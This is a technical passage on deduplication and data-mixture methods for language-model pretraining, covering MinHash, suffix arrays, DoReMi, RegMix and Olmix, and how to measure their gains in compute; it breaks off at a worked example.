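Substring removal finds passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. The program joins the corpus into one long string and sorts all its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from any position to the end. For "banana" the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" begin with the same three letters, so "ana" must occur twice. In a real corpus, the program looks for neighbours whose first 50 tokens match. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used this method on C4, a popular web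 corpus, and found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times.

The sorted list for a whole web corpus takes a lot of memory, so developers split the corpus into parts (57 for Olmo 3). As a result, they miss copies that land in different parts.

### MinHash step by step

Many duplicates differ by a few words. Lee and colleagues show two airline advertisements that are nearly identical except for the cities, countries and dates. MinHash, a method Andrei Broder published in 1997, finds such pairs.

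MinHash estimates the similarity s of two documents, which is the number of distinct word sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either one. Suppose two websites print the same bread recipe under different introductions. Each page has 350 distinct five-word sequences, and 300 of them appear on both pages. Together the pages have 350 + 350 − 300 = 400 distinct sequences, so s = 300/400 = 0.75.

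With the settings that Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb, the procedure is as follows.

1. The program splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences. "Mix the flour and the water" gives "mix the flour and the" and "the flour and the water".
2. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. It does this with 112 different hash functions, which gives 112 minima per document.
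3. The program groups the minima into 14 bands of 8.
4. It looks for documents that agree on all 8 numbers in at least one band, and treats them as duplicates.
5. It joins the matches into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong together, even if A and B don't match directly. One document from each cluster, picked at random, stays in the corpus.

Under any one hash function, each of the 400 sequences on the two recipe pages is equally likely to get the smallest number. The pages have the same minimum only if that sequence is on both, so the chance of agreement is s. With r hashes in a band, the whole band agrees with probability s^r. All b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b, which gives

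P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For the recipe pages, 0.75^8 is about 0.100, and (1 − 0.100)^14 is about 0.23, so the program catches the pair about 77 per cent of the time. More hashes give a sharper cutoff, as a comparison with Lee and colleagues' settings shows.

| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
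| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

The sharper version needs 9,000 hashes per document, 80 times as many. Penedo and colleagues decided that computing fewer hashes was worth the extra errors. Lee and colleagues also checked each candidate pair by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

### Memorized text and leaked tests

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicates and one without repeated passages. They then generated text from each model without a prompt. After one epoch on the original, 1.9 per cent of the generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. The figure was 0.19 per cent for the version without near-duplicates and 0.14 per cent for the version without repeated passages.

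The effect on training efficiency was smaller. Models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text about as well as models trained on the original text, and in some cases their perplexity was up to 10 per cent lower. Substring removal shrank C4 by 7 per cent, so a full pass took 7 per cent less compute. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.08, before counting any improvement in perplexity.

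Duplicate text raises privacy and copyright concerns because a model is more likely to memorize and repeat a phone number or news article that hundreds of sites have copied. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from models' input text, cites earlier findings that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, and that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. It also cites later studies that used this research to extract copyrighted text from leading models. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that deduplication makes attacks that exploit memorized data considerably less successful.

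*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models memorize less after deduplication, but warns that no method that can run on a pretraining corpus finds every duplicate. Deduplication also does not remove sensitive text that appears only once, such as a password. Lee and colleagues add that attributions often repeat across documents, so removing repeated substrings may delete a quotation's attribution but leave the quotation.

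Duplicates also distort test results. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, 14.4 per cent of the validation examples had a near-duplicate in the training set. Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on a different news corpus, had a perplexity (lower is better) of 10.1 on validation examples with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. Removing the overlapping examples from the validation set would have raised the model's measured perplexity without changing the model.

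### Why removing more did not help

Removing duplicates from a whole corpus may improve the resulting model very little. Because duplicates can be harmful, Penedo and colleagues expected this to work better than removing them from each part separately. They started with 36 trillion tokens of cleaned text and worked back from the newest Common Crawl snapshot, discarding any document that matched one already kept. This removed up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on the remaining text was barely better than one trained with no deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier public corpus.

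To find out why, the team trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the process had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text it had removed, which they first deduplicated by itself. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting.

For example, suppose a good article stays online for years and appears in 50 snapshots, while a spam page disappears within weeks and appears in one. Deduplicating across all snapshots leaves one copy of each, so the spam page's weight relative to the article rises fiftyfold. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves 50 copies of the article and one of the spam page. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated within each snapshot, they had 20 trillion tokens left, and the data matched RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds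 of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from small clusters can do harm. Milder global methods, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, also gave worse results than deduplicating within snapshots.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested whether copying is a sign of quality. They sampled the DCLM baseline corpus in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each sample.

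| Sample | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Random documents after global deduplication | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Whole groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |

A random sample of a huge corpus contains few repeats, but documents with many copies are more likely to be sampled, and favouring them seems to help. The dataset in the third row excludes over 96 per cent of the documents and still does well. The last row shows that training on all the copies is harmful. Some of the drop in performance from global deduplication may be due to the software, because another team's deduplicated version of the same corpus scored 43.6 on CORE.

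Several developers now remove duplicates from the whole dataset and then deliberately repeat good documents. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to more than a thousand languages, records how many copies each document had. Its quality rules rejected an unusually large share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies, so the developers repeat documents between these extremes, up to ten times. Olmo 3's developers repeat documents that score well with a quality classifier. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, calls this control over later repetition the most important benefit of deduplication. How many copies to keep is now more of an open research question than how to find duplicates.

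### What duplicates cost in compute

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of the harm from duplicate text. Its models had 34 to 344 million parameters and were trained on text that was 90 per cent unique and 10 per cent a small pool of documents repeated many times. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. That run did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67 per cent of the compute, so removing the repeats would be equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute. For the smallest model, the figure was about 1.2 times.

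These are worst cases with artificial repetition, and the conversion from loss to compute depends on a curve fitted to six training runs. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a more natural example, a small model for manufacturing text. After deduplication, the model needed 35 per cent fewer training steps to reach the same score on one test. The energy saving was 33 per cent after subtracting the energy used for deduplication, again a gain by a factor of about 1.5.

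Both comparisons start from text that still contains its duplicates, which few developers would use today. For a restriction on research, the relevant gain is from replacing a known method with a new one, and it looks much smaller. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight combinations of methods on models with 1.4 billion parameters. The score was 40.1 without deduplication and between 40.2 and 41.7 with the eight combinations, and chance could explain some of these small differences. With 7 billion parameters, a combination of MinHash and substring removal scored 55.4. A method that needs less computation scored 55.5 using a Bloom filter, a compact record of which word sequences have already appeared.

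In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a deduplication method from the Chinese company Tencent. It splits documents into short passages, counts each passage across the whole corpus, and sets the number of copies to keep based on the passage's frequency and length. It keeps about a dozen copies of a short passage that occurs 33 times, but usually only one copy of a passage of 512 characters or more. The researchers tested the method on a 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu, training each model on 295 billion tokens.

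| Method | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 51.9 |
| MinHash | 51.5 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then substring removal | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then the new method | 52.9 |

The new method scores one point higher than no deduplication, but only 0.1 points higher than the substring removal that Lee and colleagues published five years earlier. MinHash alone shrank the corpus to 1.01 trillion tokens and slightly lowered the score.

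### Known methods and new variants

Deduplication is harder to classify than quality filtering or mixing because the same operation serves several purposes. A developer who removes 500 copies of someone's home address protects that person and avoids wasting compute on the copies. Under the book-site treaty's wording, a new variant designed for privacy would be restricted if it also made training 2 per cent more efficient. Li and colleagues built their software for finding test questions in training data on Lee and colleagues' deduplication software, so a ban on such tools would also make tests less reliable.

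The basic methods are also already public and can't be withdrawn. Bloom filters date from 1970 and suffix arrays from 1993. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Pythia among the models whose developers removed near-duplicates, and anyone can download the code of Lee, Penedo or the Olmo team. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current pipeline that uses exact hashing, MinHash and a final check by edit distance. Lee and colleagues or their predecessors were using all three by 2021.

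Running such software on a new crawl with published settings is applying a known method, while inventing a new rule for which copies to keep and training models to test it is research. Tuning the settings falls in between, and it can matter more than inventing a rule. Li and colleagues compared two models trained on data deduplicated with a Bloom filter. The model scored 32.0 on MMLU when the filter could delete repeated passages as short as 5 tokens and 44.3 when the minimum was 13, though the two runs also split the corpus differently. The lower minimum can delete a line such as "1 stick of butter" from a recipe because other recipes contain it. A developer who finds a better setting has learned something others could use, even though the software is old.

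To show that a new variant gives a material gain, its developer should compare it with the best public method, properly tuned, not with raw text. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' gain on FineWeb-Edu is tiny. Their result on web pages containing program code, where the average score rose from 38.0 to 41.4, can't be judged because they compared it only with text that hadn't been deduplicated. The developer should also repeat the runs with different random samples, since a difference of 0.1 points could easily be chance, and remove test questions from both corpora so that leaks don't raise either model's score.

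A test of deduplication has to use a sample large enough to contain duplicates. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document was unique, so a test on that sample would have shown no benefit from deduplication. They used 350 billion tokens for their own comparisons, about twelve times as many as in their filter tests. A reviewer with less compute could sample whole groups of duplicates, as Fang and colleagues did, so that a small corpus has the same pattern of repetition as the large one.

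The effect of duplicates also depends on model size. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that a document and its translation produce similar parameter updates in a more capable model but unrelated updates in a weaker one. Limiting the number of unique documents hardly harmed small models but did harm larger ones. A method that removes translations and paraphrases could therefore appear useless in a small test and still save compute in a large run.

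## Choosing the proportions of data sources

Once a developer has cleaned, filtered and deduplicated each source, the last step is to set the data mixture. With k sources, this is a list of weights w_1 to w_k, none of them negative, that add up to one. A weight of 0.2 for code means that one training token in five comes from code. The developer wants

the w that minimizes L(θ(w))

where θ(w) stands for the large model's parameters after training on mixture w, and L is that model's loss on text outside the training set. With 17 sources and weights in steps of 5 per cent there are more than seven billion candidates, so developers search with proxy models and hope that a mixture which suits a small model also suits a large one.

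They can also skip the search and follow a simple rule. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes several. Equal sampling gives every source the same weight. Proportional sampling weights each source by its size, so training makes the same number of passes through all of them. Temperature sampling lies in between. It raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 2, for example, shares of 90 and 10 per cent become 75 and 25. These rules need almost no computation, and the survey treats equal and proportional sampling as strong baselines that any learned mixture ought to beat.

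### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) proposed using two small models and no benchmarks to search for mixture weights that make a model perform well on every data source.

1. The developer trains a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. The developer trains a proxy model of the same size. At each step, the software measures the proxy's excess loss on each source, which is how much worse the proxy predicts that source than the finished reference model does.
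3. The software raises the weights of the sources with high excess loss, and those sources then count for more in the proxy's next parameter update.
4. At the end, the developer averages the weights over all the steps and throws the proxy away.
5. The developer trains the large model on text sampled in the averaged proportions.

The objective is

min over θ, max over w, of Σ w_i × (proxy's loss on source i − reference model's loss on source i)

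where θ now stands for the proxy's parameters. The maximum puts all the weight on the source where the proxy lags furthest, so the proxy has to improve there. Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps the weight away from text that no model can predict, such as lists of random serial numbers. Both models do badly on such text, so the excess is small. It is also small on text so easy that the proxy has already learned it.

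In practice the weights move gradually. Write λ_i for the excess loss on source i, averaged over its tokens, with negative values for single tokens set to zero. Each step then computes

v_i = w_i × e^(η × λ_i)

new w_i = (1 − c) × v_i / (v_1 + … + v_k) + c / k

The experiments used a step size η of 1. The constant c was 0.001, which keeps every source's weight slightly above zero. The example below uses invented excess losses to show one update for three sources that start with equal weights.

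| Source | Old weight | Excess loss λ | e^λ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 33.3% | 0.5 | 1.649 | 41.5% |
| Encyclopedia | 33.3% | 0.2 | 1.221 | 30.7% |
| Program code | 33.3% | 0.1 | 1.105 | 27.8% |

If the same excess losses recurred for ten steps, web pages would end up with about 94 per cent of the weight. Normally the proxy improves on a source as its weight rises, so the excess loss shrinks and the weight shifts to other sources. The weights can vary a lot during training, so the method uses their average.

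Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources whose makers had set the weights by judgement. The reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters, and the large model had 8 billion. The search raised the share of general web pages from 11 to 61 per cent and cut research papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. Average accuracy on five tests rose by 6.5 points, and perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable sources need few examples, and that training on the other sources also improves the model's predictions on these.

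DoReMi's best-known claim is a 2.6-fold saving in training steps. The model trained with its weights reached the baseline model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, a ratio of 2.67. But the search for those weights used 8 per cent of the compute of the full run, equivalent to 16,000 steps. Including the search reduces the saving to about 2.2-fold (200,000 ÷ 91,000), although a developer who reuses the weights needs to run it only once. The result was weaker on a second corpus, with eight sources, where one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

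### Regression on many small models

While DoReMi trains one proxy model for a long time, *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) briefly trains hundreds of much smaller ones and analyzes the results with ordinary statistics.

1. They drew 512 random mixtures, spread widely around the proportions in which the text was available.
2. They trained a model with 1 million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture.
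3. They recorded every model's loss on one target text, the general web pages in The Pile.
4. They fitted a function that predicts this loss from the weights. The simplest choice is linear, loss = b_0 + b_1 × w_1 + … + b_k × w_k. A program called LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, predicted better because it can capture the way sources interact.
5. They used the function to predict the loss for a large number of new mixtures and averaged the 100 best. A million predictions take less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor.
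6. They trained the large model on that average.

The method assumes that mixtures keep their rank order as models and training runs grow. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens of a different mixture. The predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true one, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.88 for the linear function.

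The 64 models also show roughly how much a better choice of proportions can improve a model. They used the same sources in different random proportions, and their average benchmark scores ranged from 43.7 to 47.9.

Someone still has to choose the target text. Liu and colleagues chose web pages because the loss on them tracked benchmark scores more closely than the loss on other text, including Wikipedia. The benchmarks therefore had some influence on the mixture, even though the search itself never used them.

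### Olmix and mixtures that have to change

By 2026 the regression method had many variants, which differed in proxy size, number of runs and regression function, often with little justification. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared these options while preparing the training data for Olmo 3. Most of their tests used models with 1 billion parameters and the DCLM corpus, split into 24 topics. They scored each model by the loss it assigned to correct answers on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.

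Proxies with 1 million parameters turned out to be too small. Their ranking of mixtures had a correlation of only 0.73 with that of the 1-billion-parameter models, while proxies with 15 million parameters or more reached about 0.9. This seems to contradict RegMix, but when Chen and colleagues read the public RegMix code, they found that its "1-million" model was closer to 15 million. (Liu and colleagues had left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up most of such a small model.)

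The number of proxy runs only has to grow in line with the number of sources, not with its square as earlier papers had assumed. For m sources, 3 × (m + 1) runs were enough, or 75 runs for 24 topics. The best function depended on how many runs were available, which may explain why each earlier paper had favoured its own. With 75 or more runs, the best fit came from a log-linear function,

f(w) = c + e^(a_1 × w_1 + … + a_m × w_m)

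fitted separately for each task.

Most earlier methods also assumed an unlimited supply of every source. If a developer has 50 billion tokens of code and plans to train on a trillion tokens, a mixture with 40 per cent code would repeat the code eight times. Olmix caps each weight so that no source repeats more than a set number of times, usually four, which in this example limits code to 20 per cent. The cap should apply to the final weights but not to the proxy runs, because runs with extreme mixtures give more information for fitting the function.

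The mixture with the best predicted score did not produce the best large model. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from proportional weights. The fitted function had evidently captured some noise.

The other half of the study deals with how to update the weights as developers keep adding, removing and revising sources, since every change makes the old weights out of date. Olmix keeps the ratios among the unchanged sources, treats those sources as a single block, and searches only for the weights of the block and the new material. If three sources have weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and a new search gives the block 40 per cent and a fourth source 60 per cent, the final weights are 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent.

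Chen and colleagues tested reusing old ratios over five updates that took a corpus from 24 groups of text to 64. Searching from scratch after every update took 832 proxy runs and improved the final score by 12.2 per cent over proportional sampling. Reusing the old ratios took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6 per cent. Reuse works less well when the new and old text affect the same tasks, as code and web pages about software do. A compromise that also recomputed the weight of those web pages when new code was added took 272 runs and improved the score by 12.0 per cent.

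The best mixture from the compromise reached the proportional mixture's final score in about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000, a factor of 3.05. This is the largest saving that any of these studies reports for a mixture used on a larger model than the one that produced it. However, the search had optimized the weights for the same 52 tasks that measured the gain. The proportional mixture was also a weak baseline for a test suite that includes code and mathematics, because a corpus of mostly web text contains little of either.

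### Learned weights against simple ones

Three studies compared methods on The Pile, using the 17 sources that remain available after copyright removals and large models with 1 billion parameters. Each introduced its own method, starting with RegMix in 2024. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a July preprint, introduced ByDoRe, which returns to DoReMi's approach of adjusting weights while a proxy trains but replaces the single list of weights with a probability distribution over lists. At each step, a small network sets the distribution based on the proxy's current losses. The software then draws a mixture from the distribution and uses the loss on separate validation text to adjust the network. This reduces the swings that occur with DoReMi. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended RegMix so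 that the mixture changes five times during training, using losses recorded throughout the proxies' training.

The table gives average scores on 13 or 14 benchmarks. Scores are not comparable across columns because the studies used different training lengths and ran the benchmarks differently.

| Mixture | Liu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights of The Pile | 45.1 | 45.75 | 44.80 |
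| General web pages only | 46.8 | 47.83 | not tested |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 47.94 | 47.10 |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 48.22 | 47.41 |
| ByDoRe | not tested | 48.50 | not tested |
| REGMIX-D | not tested | not tested | 48.44 |

All the learned mixtures beat the hand-set weights, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. But a developer could have had most of that gain by training only on general web pages, which requires no search. DoReMi did no better than web pages alone in one study and 0.1 points better in the other, while RegMix did 0.5 and 0.4 points better. The 0.28-point difference between RegMix and ByDoRe could easily be due to chance.

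The mixtures behind these scores are very different. RegMix gave general web pages 87 per cent of the weight and Wikipedia 2 per cent, while ByDoRe gave them 59 and 31 per cent. These two mixtures, DoReMi and the web-only corpus range from 59 to 100 per cent web text, yet their scores are within 0.7 points of each other. Many different mixtures seem to be about equally good, and The Pile's original weights, with only 11 per cent general web text, were outside that range. The benchmarks mostly test common sense, reading and school science, and none requires writing a computer program, so being bad at code does not lower the score of a model trained only on web pages.

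REGMIX-D's 1.0-point lead over RegMix is more interesting because RegMix is a reasonable baseline. All 26 variants that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix, so the lead is less likely to be due to luck.

In an earlier study, *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used equal sampling as the baseline. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of two, three or seven sources, and tested DoReMi, three other published methods and a plain search over ten mixtures. None of the five consistently beat equal sampling. Together, the methods won 17 of 30 comparisons, and DoReMi won three of its six. DoReMi did worst on a mixture of web pages, code and Wikipedia, where it raised average perplexity from 41.6 to 48.5. The test slightly favors equal sampling because the average counts every source equally, but a method that searches for good weights should have been able to find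 equal ones.

Chen and colleagues attributed the failures to the methods' estimates of how much one source helps another, which were often wrong. The methods' formulas relating weights to loss fitted the data well. Their own method, Aioli, repeatedly estimates these effects during the main training run by switching briefly between test mixtures. It achieved lower perplexity than equal weights in all six cases, but by only 0.27 points on average, or about 1 per cent.

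*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports much larger gains. It argues that RegMix and Olmix draw their random mixtures too close together, especially when there are hundreds of groups of text, so the proxy runs reveal little about any one group. In a LinMix proxy run, nearly every group is either absent or at its maximum weight. A linear function then fits well, and the final mixture gives the most useful groups their maximum weight. In the table, the first three columns show results for models with 1 billion parameters, and the last two for models with 4 billion. The 1-billion-parameter models used web text, split into 24 topics or into 288 combinations of topic and format. Bits per byte is a form of loss, so lower is better.

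| Mixture | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups | Common Pile, 288 groups (bits per byte) | GSM8K, 40 groups | MATH, 40 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 54.3% | 54.1% | 0.890 | 21.4% | 16.2% |
| RegMix | 56.3% | 54.7% | 0.878 | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| Olmix | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.850 | 29.4% | 20.2% |
| LinMix | 56.8% | 61.5% | 0.834 | 33.7% | 26.6% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. Each method produced a separate mixture for each target, but the MATH column uses the mixtures meant for GSM8K. The improvement on MATH shows that the GSM8K mixture made the model better at mathematics in general, not only at GSM8K. It does not show that the model improved at everything, and the mixture for HellaSwag gave less weight to mathematics and code. The closest thing to a broad measure is the loss on the Common Pile, a varied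 corpus of openly licensed text. LinMix cut that loss by 6 per cent, and by 2 per cent in a different set-up with 40 groups. Baniecki and colleagues trained each target model only once, so small differences in the table mean little. RegMix's fall on GSM8K from 21.4 to 13.5 per cent is not a small difference, and it happened even though the search was meant to raise that score.

### How often learned weights transfer

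The studies differ too much to give one success rate, but they show where transfer tends to fail. Transfer from a small model to a larger one is often the easier part. In Xie and colleagues' tests, proxies with 70 million, 150 million, 280 million and 1 billion parameters all produced mixtures that improved the 8-billion-parameter model on every source. But the largest proxy gave a worse mixture than the 280-million-parameter one, and its weights favoured a different web source. The weights RegMix derived from tiny proxies still beat the hand-set ones on most tests with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

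Going from a short run to a long one causes more problems. In the Aioli study, Chen and colleagues limited each search to half the compute of one full run, so the methods had to learn from shortened runs. Under this limit, the methods beat equal weights in 11 of 30 comparisons, down from 17. With all seven sources, every method did worse than equal weights, which had a perplexity of 26.4, compared with 26.7 to 37.7 for the learned mixtures.

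Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of sources by importance can reverse when the training data grows tenfold. They then built a hard case with only two sources, code from GitHub and emails from Enron. Hand-set weights averaged 37.7 per cent, ByDoRe 38.4 and DoReMi 38.2. RegMix averaged only 33.2, and two other methods that extrapolate from small runs also did worse than the hand-set weights. Repetition may partly explain their low scores, because the Enron emails amount to less than two gigabytes and a short proxy run reveals little about the effect of repeating them many times in a long run.

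High rank correlations can also overstate how useful a proxy is. A random set of mixtures includes some terrible ones, and a proxy that separates those from the decent ones will score well even if the developer cannot use it to pick the best of the top ten, which is what they need it for.

### What a search costs

The figures in this table come from the studies or from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

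| Search | Proxy runs | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ByDoRe | One model with 1 million parameters | 2.4 × 10^16 |
| DoReMi, as Yuan and colleagues estimate it | Not stated | 2.1 × 10^18 |
| RegMix | 512 models with 1 million parameters | 3.1 × 10^18 |
| DoReMi, as Liu and colleagues estimate it | Not stated | 3.7 × 10^19 |
| Olmix, five updates with partial reuse | 272 models with 30 million parameters | 1.5 × 10^20 |
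| DoReMi, original experiment | Two models with 280 million parameters | 4 × 10^20 |
| LinMix, 288 groups | 1,024 models with 60 million parameters | 7.4 × 10^20 |

Estimates of DoReMi's compute differ by a factor of almost 200, so a claim that a new method needs a hundredth as much depends heavily on which version of DoReMi it is compared with. ByDoRe's search takes very little compute. An H100 at full speed would finish it in 24 seconds, although in practice it would take longer because so small a model would use the chip inefficiently.

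The LinMix search took nearly four times as much compute as one of the 1-billion-parameter models it was used for. A search on that scale is only worthwhile if the developer uses the result for a much larger training run. It would add less than 0.1% to the compute of a run at the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. No proxy run or complete search in the table comes near the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

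### The size of the gain from mixing alone

The experiments on The Pile changed only the proportions of the sources, so the results measure mixing without filtering. They suggest that optimizing the proportions gives a large gain over a bad mixture but a small one over a sensible mixture. Replacing The Pile's hand-set weights with DoReMi's cut training steps by a factor of 2.6, or 2.2 with the search included. But in later tests, general web text alone scored about as well as DoReMi's weights, so the algorithm itself probably accounts for little of that reduction. When learned mixtures beat web text alone or equal weights, they did so by about half a point on benchmarks or 1 per cent in perplexity, and they often did worse. REGMIX-D gained an extra point, which suggests that changing the mixture during training may help, but so far the evidence comes from one corpus and one model size.

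Olmix's factor of 3.05 and LinMix's mathematics scores show that mixing can help much more when the developer knows which abilities matter and the corpus is short of relevant text. The gains on those tasks are real, but they come largely from training the model more on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues' survey lists limited transfer between objectives, and between validation sets, among the field's unsolved problems.

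Mixing also becomes more like filtering as the groups get smaller. With 288 groups, LinMix gives many of them zero weight, which filters out whole categories of web page. A good quality classifier would probably provide some of LinMix's advantage at this level, and a developer who already uses one would then gain less from LinMix.

A reviewer could therefore credit mixing with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 to 3 when it replaces badly chosen or purely proportional weights, on the tasks used to choose the new weights. These studies don't provide enough evidence to credit a new mixing method with a broad gain much above 1 when it replaces a competent older one. Filtering has a stronger record than mixing, because no mixing study reports a saving as large as FineWeb-Edu's on MMLU.

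## Measuring a data improvement in units of compute

Most of the savings reported in the filtering and mixing studies come from a single comparison, in which one training run reached another's score with fewer tokens or steps. This gives a ratio at only one score and doesn't show how much of it was due to chance. Deciding whether a gain is "dramatic" requires a better measurement, and researchers have a fairly standard way to make one.

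### How to measure the gain

1. The developer fixes the model and the training recipe. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, lists what must stay the same: the architecture, tokenizer, optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), other settings, training code, numerical precision and evaluation.
2. The developer prepares an old and a new corpus and changes nothing else. To measure a filter, both corpora should come from the same pool of text. Otherwise the result also includes differences in extraction and deduplication.
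3. The developer trains models on each corpus at several compute budgets, preferably spread over a factor of a hundred or more. The same budget can pay for a large model and little text or a small model and a lot of text, so the developer tries several sizes at each budget and keeps the best.
4. The developer gives all the models the same tests and fits a curve of score against compute for each corpus.
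5. The developer picks a score, reads off the compute that each corpus needs to reach it, and divides one by the other.
6. The developer adds the compute that curation used, including any test models.
7. The developer repeats some runs with different random starting points and reports a range for the gain.

With the cost of curation included, the calculation is

gain at score s = (training compute to reach s with the old data + cost of preparing it) ÷ (the same sum for the new data)

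The gain can change with s, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at budget C. A single figure such as "2×" is the value of that function at one budget, and means little unless the developer states the budget or the score.

A thorough measurement takes a lot of compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study, used 53 models for each corpus, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training them took roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP per corpus, but no single run reached the drafts' reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

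### Why training loss cannot settle it

A model's loss on its own training text cannot be used to measure a data improvement, because easy text gives a low loss even when the model has learned little. Each corpus also has a minimum loss that even a perfect model could not go below, because some of the text is unpredictable.

Measuring both models on a third text removes this problem, but the result then depends on which text the developer picks. Training on FineWeb-Edu improved predictions of research papers and worsened predictions of Reddit posts, so either corpus could appear better.

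Benchmark accuracy is closer to what a judge cares about, but it is a poor guide for small models. On a four-option test, a weak model scores about 25 per cent whatever its training data. As models improve, accuracy rises quickly over a fairly narrow range of ability and then levels off near the top, so a straight line fitted to a few scores can be badly wrong.

The Apple study gets round this by fitting two curves. The first predicts the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, using a standard formula for a model with P parameters trained on D tokens:

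L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest loss the formula allows. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. The researchers fit A, B, E, α and β to the runs. They measure L in bits per byte, which is the total surprise in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so the units don't depend on how a tokenizer splits words.

The second curve converts that loss into accuracy:

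accuracy = c_2 + c_1 / (1 + e^(k × (L − L_0)))

This is an S-shaped curve. For a four-option test with c_2 = 0.25, c_1 = 0.75, k = 8 and L_0 = 0.8 (all invented), a loss of 1.2 gives an accuracy of 28 per cent, 1.0 gives 38 per cent and 0.8 gives 62 per cent. The first 0.2 drop in loss adds 10 points of accuracy and the second adds 25. Loss falls steadily even when accuracy barely changes, so small runs contain usable information about larger ones.

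Models trained on either corpus are now tested on the same answers, so their losses are comparable. The researchers fit the second curve separately for each corpus, because models trained on different data can have the same loss on a benchmark's answers but different accuracy. They also had to change the format of MMLU, because accuracy followed no regular curve in the usual format, where the model picks a letter from A to D. They instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option.

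Training loss is still useful for comparing models trained on the same corpus. The study compared such models by their loss on held-out parts of the corpus to find the best balance of parameters and tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains on an old and a new corpus at three budgets and gets these average scores.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
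| 10^19 | 40 | 44 |
| 10^20 | 46 | 49 |
| 10^21 | 52 | 54 |

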